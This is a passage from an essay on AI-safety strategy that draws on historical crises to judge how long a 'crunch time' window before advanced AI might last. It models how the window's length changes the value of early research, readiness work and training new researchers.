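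Those laws mostly gave officials money and wide powers, and left the details for later. Some economists also wanted Congress to change bankruptcy law so that the banks' lenders would have to become part-owners. Swagel thought this was hopeless during a crisis, because the last major change to that law had followed years of debate. By analogy, a parliament might pass a law within two weeks that lets officials halt a training run, but it would probably need much longer to agree on which research counts as safety work.

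Quick decisions can also make things worse. In 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum. Russia decided on its first preparations for war on 25 July, before Britain's attempts at mediation could make progress. Austria-Hungary didn't want mediation to succeed. Some of the people in charge preferred the risk of a large war to a diplomatic settlement, whereas advice on how to use a short window often assumes that everyone wants to avoid disaster.

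### What took longer

As soon as the Treasury had the money, it found that its plan to buy the banks' bad mortgage assets in auctions would be slow to carry out. In *Recapitalizing the Banking System* (2018), Jester, Nason and Norton, who had all worked on the rescue at the Treasury, write that there were more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities, each based on its own pool of loans. Advisers told them that even test auctions for a few hundred million dollars would probably have to wait until December.

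The Treasury met its deadline by buying shares in the banks instead, which was simpler because one set of terms could cover every kind of bank, from small local lenders to global firms. It designed the programme, worth up to $250 billion, and presented it to the banks within ten days of the law's passage.

Even sending people money takes months. The Bush administration proposed a package of tax rebates in early January 2008, and it became law in mid-February. The government paid out most of the money between 28 April and 11 July, although it already had a tax agency with the records it needed.

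The Covid-19 vaccines show the contrast most clearly because their designers worked so quickly. Moderna and government scientists settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome was published. A volunteer received the first dose on 16 March, and the United States authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, a week after authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

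| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| Published genome to finished design | 2 |
| Finished design to first dose in a trial | 63 |
| First dose to emergency authorisation | 277 |

Designing the COVID-19 vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. Most of the remaining time went into making doses, recruiting volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill. This was still very fast by past standards. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* calls the couple of months between genome and trials unprecedented, and Park, Lagniton and colleagues (2021), in *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*, contrast the total time of less than a year with the years a vaccine usually takes.

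Making enough vaccine for the whole world took longer still. Yudkowsky's complaint about vaccine factories concerns governments' willingness to produce more, which is a separate problem from how quickly a factory can be built. A government facing dangerous AI could run into both problems. It might agree to an inspection scheme within days, but then be slow to pay for the equipment and have to wait for engineers to develop it.

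Part of the Cuban settlement was also slow. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the United States did so in 1963. The promise helped end the crisis because Khrushchev could wait for the removal. A promise to install monitoring equipment in data centres would be much less useful if the AI it was meant to monitor might be finished before the equipment arrived.

### Work finished beforehand

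On 15 October 1962, film from the previous day's flight over Cuba reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington just before 10 a.m., and analysts there had identified the missiles by 4 p.m. They could do this in six hours because the government already had the spy planes, the cameras and a staff trained to read the pictures. *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an account by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which later took over the centre's work, says the discovery was not luck.

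The vaccine developers relied on research into earlier coronaviruses. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. Researchers working on MERS, a related disease, had found that two small changes could hold the protein in its original shape, which trains the immune system better. According to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*, both Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used this stabilised spike, and their vaccines were 94.1 and 95 percent effective in the main trials. *Advanced Vaccine Design Strategies against SARS-CoV-2 and Emerging Variants* adds that experience with SARS, MERS and influenza saved researchers much trial and error. If the new virus had belonged to an unfamiliar family, designing the vaccine could have taken months or years instead of two days.

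Preparation for one emergency sometimes helps in another. After a banking panic in 1907, Congress passed a law in 1908 that let banks issue emergency currency. American banks could use this currency when the approach of war froze the world's financial markets in 1914. The British government had to improvise. It extended a one-day bank holiday by three days and rushed through new banknotes and a delay on debt payments.

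The Treasury's 2008 memo was more useful as a list of alternatives than as a finished plan. Its four options were to buy the bad assets, insure them, put money directly into banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, preferred to buy the assets and originally asked Congress for money to do that. But the final law defined "troubled asset" broadly enough to include bank shares, so he could switch to buying those when auctions for the bad assets proved too slow.

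Germany had fewer options in the July Crisis than it once had. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Oliver Stein, 1914-1918-online, 2021) describes a plan to defeat France in about forty days and then move the army east against Russia. The plan set each day's destination in advance. In 1913 the chief of the general staff dropped the alternative of sending most of the army east at the start. On 1 August 1914, leaders in Berlin briefly believed that Britain might stay neutral and tried to switch to a war against Russia alone, but the army no longer had a current plan for one. The government had also done very little economic planning for a long war.

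The National Archives (UK)'s *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* describes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's argument that railway timetables caused the war. Mombauer's account makes this hard to accept in full, because Austria-Hungary's leaders had chosen to fight Serbia weeks before the large armies began to move. The timetables better explain how a war over Serbia spread to Belgium and France. An AI company or government could make the same mistake by preparing in detail for one kind of emergency, such as a single company racing ahead, and giving up the tools it would need for another.

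### A deadline everyone knew

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, involved no such delay in recognition, because the deadline was a known date. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would treat the new year as 1900. A bank might then calculate a century of interest, or a power company's control system might stop.

Programmers had pointed out the Y2K problem decades earlier, but most large organisations began serious repairs only in the 1990s. The work took several years because dates were scattered through enormous amounts of old code that few people still understood. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated the cost to the country at about $100 billion. Few serious failures occurred when 2000 arrived, and people still disagree about how many there would have been without the repairs.

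Engineers preparing for Y2K could set a test computer's clock to the year 2000, see what broke, and fix it before the real date. People preparing for superintelligence can't test a safety method on it in the same way, and they don't know when it will arrive. Y2K also suggests that knowing the date isn't enough to make people start early. But much of the repair work was programming that could be checked, which AI now does well, so an equally large repair job might take far less time today.

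### How far the comparison holds

All of these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. A crisis that a few officials settled quietly, or an alarm that came to nothing, is less likely to appear in a list like this one. The average of the four delays in recognition is therefore almost useless for predicting the length of the next one. The sources are also biased, because Swagel and Jester and colleagues were describing decisions they had helped make. Swagel admits that his paper will look defensive. The dates in these accounts are easier to trust than the claims that the policies worked.

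The 2008 law proves that a divided Congress can approve $700 billion in 13 days, but not that it usually would. The vaccines are famous partly because they arrived so fast, so most new medical products will probably take more than eleven months, but even that isn't a fixed minimum. Governments could have deliberately infected volunteers to get results sooner, for example, and might take that sort of risk in a worse emergency.

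AI progress may also accelerate in a way that these problems mostly didn't. Soviet crews could assemble missiles only at a limited rate. Covid-19 did spread exponentially at first, and a bank run grows as frightened customers alarm others, so acceleration isn't unique to AI. But the virus's spike protein changed little enough in 2020 that a vaccine designed in January still worked in December, whereas a safety method designed for January's AI might have to work on a far more capable system by December.

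AI would therefore change more during any delay in noticing. In the earlier example, the pace of AI progress has just doubled and each further doubling takes half as long as the last. During a four-week delay like the one in 1962, AI would now make as much progress as it made in a little over eight weeks at the old speed. If the delay came nine months from now, the equivalent would be more than 32 weeks. The delays in the table may therefore understate how much AI could change before anyone reacts.

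The other large difference is that AI could supply a great deal of new expert labour, which nobody had in any of these crises. In 2008, enough capable AI analysts might have made the auctions in the Treasury's original plan possible in October, since pricing 20,000 securities is mostly desk work. They couldn't have replaced the House vote on the law, but they might have helped negotiators find a version that would pass the first time.

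Extra labour would have made less difference in the other cases. Austro-Hungarian leaders had agreed on the text of their ultimatum by 14 July 1914, then waited nine more days to deliver it, mainly so that soldiers could finish the harvest and the French president could leave Russia. The vaccine trials had to wait for participants to become infected. With AI's help, people could therefore probably finish more analysis, drafting and design in a short window than they did in past crises, but those crises remain a better guide to work that depends on votes, factories or human bodies.

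Past crises may also be a good guide to delays in recognition. In 1962, even thousands of AI analysts could have saved at most six hours in analyzing the film from Cuba. The four-week delay before that happened because officials didn't want to fly over the western end of the island, and because the weather was bad when they finally agreed to.

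## How the length of the window changes what preparation is worth

Preparation such as the spy planes and trained analysts of 1962 takes time and money that people could spend on something else. Whether similar preparation is worthwhile for crunch time depends on how long the window lasts. A warehouse of masks, a trained research team and a contract for computing power would all help if the window lasted a year. If it lasted a week, the team and the contract might contribute almost nothing.

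### Reasons to work early and reasons to wait

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 paper by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, asks when people should do work meant to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes. Ord expected to have decades, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Although he wasn't writing about crunch time, his reasoning applies to any deadline.

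The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the less people know about what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years on one way of making self-improving AI safe, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he was writing would be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

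Ord gave four reasons for working early. Course corrections help more the sooner they come. Lasting improvements, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, give more years of use if they are made early. Some early work leads to more work being done later, and Ord thought an hour of building a movement could well yield a hundred hours of work. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before. He was least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

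Ord advised people to build general resources first, such as money, trained people and political influence, and to leave most direct research on particular dangers until later. General resources keep their value when plans change. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible, or that draws in academics who will do much more of it.

This advice assumes that the later period is long enough to turn resources into finished work. A billion dollars doesn't make AI safer until someone has chosen projects, bought computing power and got results.

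### Unknown deadlines

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, agreed with much of Ord's argument but added a reason to do more direct research early. Many people will work on a danger that is sixty years away before it arrives, but only those who start soon can help with one that is ten years away. Extra work usually achieves less when a lot has already been done, so an hour of work counts for more if the danger comes early.

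Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Doubling the work from 10 person-years to 20 then helps as much as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one extra unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total. He used this to compare AI that arrives soon (S), within 20 years, with AI that arrives later (L), in 20 to 70 years:

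v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of a little extra work on a case, p is the probability of that case, n is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. By the median estimates of researchers at the institute, the early case was only 0.22 times as likely as the late one, but today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the late case would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so extra direct work on the early case was worth about three times as much as on the late one.

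Cotton-Barratt got a different answer from a second model, which assumes that work attracts more work. In this model, both fields keep growing exponentially, and adding 1 percent to the work done so far adds 1 percent to the total at every later date. Work on the late case was then about 50 percent more valuable than work on the early case.

Both figures are very uncertain. In the first model, multiplying everybody's lowest estimates gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither case outweighs the other by several orders of magnitude and that people may be neglecting the early one. One psychological reason he suggested for the neglect is that someone who spent twenty years preparing for a 1 percent chance will look as if they wasted those years if AI doesn't come soon.

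### A team of twelve

Ord and Cotton-Barratt wrote about when a danger arrives, but the length of the window also matters, as a simple model shows. Suppose twelve safety researchers work for 24 months before the window opens, completing 288 person-months of work. Once it opens, AI makes them ten times as productive, so they do the equivalent of 120 person-months of work each month.

| Length of window | Work done inside it, in person-months | Share of all work done beforehand |
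|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4,320 | 6 percent |
| 12 months | 1,440 | 17 percent |
| 2 months | 240 | 55 percent |
| 1 week | 28 | 91 percent |

For a window of W months, the early share is 24 / (24 + 10W), which exceeds one half when the window is shorter than 2.4 months. Safety labour that doubled steadily, as in the earlier example, would make the boundary less sharp, but a shorter window would still raise the early share.

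A tenfold gain is optimistic for work that people have to check. If AI makes the team only three times as productive, work done before the window makes up 40 percent of the total when the window lasts 12 months and 80 percent when it lasts two months.

These figures are shares of labour, and an early month of work may be worth more or less than a late one. If nearsightedness cuts the value of early research to a tenth, as Ord thought plausible, the 288 early person-months count as only 29. Early work then supplies 2 percent of the useful total if the window lasts a year and 11 percent if it lasts two months.

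Cotton-Barratt's rule about diminishing returns implies that early research is worth more if the window is short. The team does a total of 528 person-months of work if the window lasts two months and 1,728 if it lasts twelve, so one more early person-month is worth 3.3 times as much in the short case. If the two-month window has a 23 percent chance and the twelve-month window has a 77 percent chance, each accounts for about half of the expected value of early research. The rule fails if solving the problem takes a minimum amount of work. For example, if alignment takes at least 5,000 person-months, one more early person-month won't enable a team that will reach only 528 to solve it.

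Some early work is instead worth more if the window is long. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* raises the possibility that human understanding multiplies what AI labour achieves. If a better theory made the team 10 percent more productive, it would add 144 person-months over a year-long window, as much as the whole team does in a year without AI, but only 24 over a two-month one. So the longer a planner expects the window to be, the more reason they have to improve the theory that will guide AI researchers rather than finish particular safety methods.

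### Tasks that nobody can hurry

The model treats all work as labour, but AI can't shorten every task. If a task has a lead time of L months and people need the result by the end of a W-month window, they have to start at least L − W months before the window opens. They can start a nine-month task up to three months after a 12-month window opens, but they have to start it at least three months before a six-month window or seven months before a two-month window.

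Nobody will know in advance when the window will close, so a planner can't schedule work backward from that date. A nine-month task that begins when the window opens succeeds only if the window lasts at least nine months. Each month of work done before then lets the task fit in a window one month shorter. But the earlier a planner starts, the more likely the plan is to address the wrong danger.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that building the infrastructure to stockpile protective equipment and vaccines is a prime candidate for early work, because it takes a long time and AI may not help much with it. A stockpile would still work if nobody trusted AI enough to use it for biodefence, although vaccines would help only against diseases people foresaw.

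Her other example was social consensus. She thinks an idea such as a US–China treaty to slow AI progress takes years to become familiar enough that officials would ask AI to work out the details. AI could draft many versions of the treaty quickly, but that wouldn't help much if the officials had never taken the idea seriously.

| Preparation | What sets its pace | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Code for safety experiments | Mostly work that AI can do | Inside the window, if it lasts months |
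| Clearing government offices to use advanced AI | Procurement rules, privacy rules and staff training | Before the window |
| Stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines | Factories, storage and delivery | Before the window, unless it lasts years |
| New institutions and treaties | Negotiations that can take years | Years before a short window closes |
| Choosing who leads governments and AI companies | Terms of office, and months to years to find a successor | Years before a short window closes |
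| Making a slowdown treaty a familiar idea | Years of public discussion | Years before a short window closes |

A few opportunities disappear however long the window lasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, points out that machine-learning researchers can influence companies by choosing where to work, but will lose most of that influence once AI automates their jobs, which is when the window opens under Cotra's definition. The United States and China may also find it easiest to agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will build it first. The paper argues that each would value a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of getting all of them, but that this reason to share disappears for a country that has already won.

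### Getting ready to act inside the window

Some preparation only lets people start faster and has no direct effect on safety. A funder can decide in advance who may approve a very large purchase of AI labour. A research team can list its projects, build the tools for checking AI's work and practise using them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing on a trigger point, such as AI doing half of machine-learning researchers' work. Without one, a series of modest advances could leave everyone unsure whether crunch time has begun.

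In Open Philanthropy's usual process, a junior employee found a promising project and persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. Cotra thought the organisation would need a different process to spend a billion dollars on AI labour, but she didn't know what it would look like. She also wanted it to keep checking which of its grantees' work AI could do, and to track its spending on AI labour separately to see whether that share was rising in line with AI's abilities. Governments may need to change more. Cotra thought regulators could fall behind the industry, and compared this to having horses and buggies while the industry had fast cars.

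Funders can move faster in an emergency. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants its charitable foundation had promised them, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for help. Cotra had never made a grant before, but she made about 50 in roughly six weeks, though she couldn't look into any of them very deeply. This is encouraging evidence about speed, but approving 50 requests from people who already had projects is easier than choosing one billion-dollar project for AI to carry out.

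Being ready is worth more as the window gets shorter, but only up to a point. Suppose the team of twelve needs three months to obtain AI labour, choose its projects and set up its checks, and does no useful work inside the window until then. If it did all this before the window opened, it would lose no time. The totals below include the 288 person-months of earlier research.

| Length of window | Total work, unprepared | Total work, prepared | Gain |
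|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4,248 | 4,608 | 8 percent |
| 12 months | 1,368 | 1,728 | 26 percent |
| 6 months | 648 | 1,008 | 56 percent |
| 3 months | 288 | 648 | 125 percent |
| 2 months | 288 | 528 | 83 percent |
| 1 month | 288 | 408 | 42 percent |
| 1 week | 288 | 316 | 10 percent |
| 1 day | 288 | 292 | 1 percent |

The gain is greatest when the window is exactly as long as the delay that preparation removes. In a longer window the team would have had time to get ready anyway, and in a shorter one it has little time to use what it prepared. Even the small gain in the row for one week depends on the team noticing the opening at once. If the team takes a week to recognise the opening and switch to the plan, its preparation for a week-long window is no use.

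Whether a shorter expected window justifies spending more on readiness depends on how short it is. A planner who expected three years and learns the window will last six months has reason to spend more, but if it will last only three days, the planner has reason to stop spending on readiness and finish as much safety work as possible before the window opens.

### Months now to save days later

A LessWrong post makes a similar argument about experiments on today's models, which it says reveal little about the AI that researchers really worry about, because that AI doesn't exist yet. The post predicts that 90 percent of the real work will happen between the day a company finishes training the first model that could cause a catastrophe and the day it starts using that model internally. Delay at that stage might cost the company a billion dollars of revenue a day, so its safety researchers would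 have very little time. It could be worth spending months now to save them days, or even hours.

With AI's help, the twelve researchers in the model do about four person-months of work per day. A project that occupied all twelve for three months beforehand would have to save nine days to make up for the work put into it. That seems a lot in a year-long window, but it is nearly half of the time available if a company gives its safety team only 20 days before putting an AI model to use.

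Early experiments could save time. They might show that one method is worth trying before another. Researchers can reuse the software they wrote, and managers learn who is good at attacking a safety system and who is good at studying a model's internal workings.

The results may not carry over to stronger AI. This happened in Anthropic's trial with nine copies of Claude, when the company tried the winning method on larger models. A critic of the post argued that a perfect reasoner would at worst learn nothing from a poor experiment, but that real people read too much into such results. They could begin crunch time with confident, wrong ideas and miss a fatal problem. The post's author agreed that this was a real danger.

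The time lost to misleading results can cancel the time saved by useful ones. If an experiment saves ten days when its result carries over and wastes five when it misleads, it breaks even if the result carries over one time in three. The case for reusable tools and trained people is stronger, because both can still be useful when the result is wrong. Another commenter thought that an hour of the best current research was worth about as much as an hour of research during crunch time, which would make this argument unnecessary.

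Large programming projects may be better left for later. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* argues that many project ideas will become much easier to carry out as AI improves, so deciding what to do now has become an important research skill. Its author tested this by asking whether each paper they had contributed to in 2024 had been worth doing at the time.

The advice to delay depends on the window being fairly long. If people would need ten months for a project and AI would need one, leaving it to AI would use a twelfth of a year-long window but half of a two-month window. A week-long window would end before AI could finish the project. A researcher who expects a short window might therefore start the project now, even though it takes ten times as much effort.

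### Which problems later AI can handle

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a broader version of the argument for waiting. If superintelligence turns out to be aligned, people can ask it to solve their other problems, and if it isn't, those problems won't matter. On this view, alignment is the only problem people need to prepare for.

The paper agrees about some cases. If AI is about to speed up the search for new drugs, a chemist who searches by hand today affects only the short time before it does. Nanotechnology will probably come late enough that preparing for it now has limited value, though the paper would still like a few people to learn about it. But it argues that people should prepare now if any of these conditions holds:

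- The problem arrives before AI that can help solve it. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and it would then control the superintelligence that others had hoped would restore the balance.
- An opportunity to act closes before that AI arrives, as with a treaty that takes years to negotiate or a law that sets a lasting precedent.
- Early work can make the help arrive sooner or make decision-makers more likely to use it. For example, people could collect the data for training AI on a particular problem, or give officials AI systems that are secure enough for sensitive work.

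The length of the window affects all three. If AI becomes dangerous in month 1 of a window and useful for defence in month 4, people have to get through three months without its help. Bringing the help forward by two months shortens that gap to one month. If the window lasts only two months, help in month 4 would come too late, but early work could bring it forward to month 2, before the window closes. The paper therefore says that an advance of even a few months might be enormously useful.

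The post *Which questions can't we punt?* applies similar reasoning to strategy research. It advises researchers to focus on the early part of the transition to advanced AI, because people who study the later part when it is closer will have much more AI labour and see it more clearly. It disagrees with the view that the strategy for the early period is settled and only needs carrying out.

A commenter on the post replied that nobody can be certain which topics will receive a hundred times as much work later. If a topic has a 50 percent chance of receiving that much, and today's work on it would then be useless, today's work still keeps about half its value. A planner who was certain of the later work would give today's work no value. A short window strengthens this reply. The team of twelve would need a window of 20 years to do a hundred times its earlier 288 person-months of work. To do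 that much in one year, it would need 20 times as much AI-assisted labour as it has in the model.

### Dividing effort when nobody knows the length

Suppose a funder can pay for 144 person-months of work before the window opens, on top of the 288, and has to choose among three uses. The first is more safety research. The second is readiness work, so that the team of twelve avoids its three-month delay. The third is having experienced people train twelve new researchers, which takes 12 person-months per trainee. The new researchers would join the team when the window opens and face the same delay. The table shows how much each choice adds to the total work of an unprepared team.

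| Length of window | More research now | Readiness | Twelve more researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50 percent | 10 percent | 0 |
| 2 months | 50 percent | 83 percent | 0 |
| 12 months | 11 percent | 26 percent | 79 percent |
| 3 years | 3 percent | 8 percent | 93 percent |

Each use is best for some length of window. Ord's preference for building capacity first holds for windows of a year or more, but in a week-long window the new researchers don't finish anything. The uses are also more effective together. If the funder paid for both readiness and training, a two-month window would yield 167 percent more work instead of 83 percent, because the new people could start immediately.

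If the window is equally likely to last a week, two months or twelve months, the average gains are 37 percent for research, 40 percent for readiness and 26 percent for training. If the twelve-month window has a 60 percent chance and the other two have 20 percent each, the averages become 26, 34 and 47 percent. The best choice shifts from readiness to training, so it depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. The figures also leave out nearsightedness, which would lower the value of more research now.

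A funder who spreads money among the three uses is less likely to waste all of it. Cotton-Barratt likewise thought that a field might do better with separate efforts aimed at early and late AI than with a single strategy for both. Forethought favours later scenarios for funders but accepts that short timelines are more neglected.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* studies the related choice between spending money on safety now and saving it for later. It concludes that philanthropists should probably be spending more now. One risk of waiting is that the money may disappear, as it did for researchers who were counting on the FTX Foundation.

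In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recommended planning for a wide range of dates and gave his own 80 percent range for transformative AI as 3 to 100 years. His example was a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He saw about a 20 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive first, so the book would keep 80 percent of its expected value. Since people's best option is often several times better than their second best, he guessed that a project taking five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time.

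In the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value because AI could arrive before it is finished, but he thought a project with ten times the impact would still be worth doing. Ord gave these figures before METR published its findings about Anthropic. Someone who now sees a 70 percent chance that AI will arrive within five years should expect a five-year book project to keep only 30 percent of its value.

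A preparation project succeeds if it finishes while people can still use it, so both the time until the window opens and the length of the window matter. If the window opens in four years and lasts two years, a five-year project finishes one year before the window closes. If the window lasts only two months, the same project finishes ten months too late.

Ord thinks governments and the field as a whole should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible case, while individuals can specialise instead of hedging. A researcher who can test a safety method this month should do that, and an official with a rare chance of a senior post in eight years needn't give it up. He also warns against choosing a plan mainly to avoid regret. People may feel foolish if AI makes years of their work obsolete, but that doesn't mean the original choice was wrong.

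### Measures that suit only a short window

Some measures look reasonable only if very little time is left, and they can do harm if there is more. The LessWrong forecaster who warned against desperate measures preferred preparations that would be useful in either case, such as drafting laws in advance for AI that clearly increases threats to national security.

Spending everything at the first alarm is risky because the alarm may be false. Wiblin imagined a funder that spends $10 billion on what looks like the start of an intelligence explosion, which then fizzles out. He thought fear of this mistake might also make donors hesitate until it was too late. A funder could limit both errors by spending a fixed share of its remaining money each month. At 20 percent a month, it would spend $9.3 billion of the $10 billion in the first year, but would still have $6.4 billion if the alarm proved false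 after two months.

Lost trust is harder to recover by pacing. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI arrived late, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the companies and governments. A campaigner who tells a parliament that it has three months left may get a quick vote. If AI is still advancing three years later, the campaigner may need that parliament to pass a better law, and its members will remember the first deadline.
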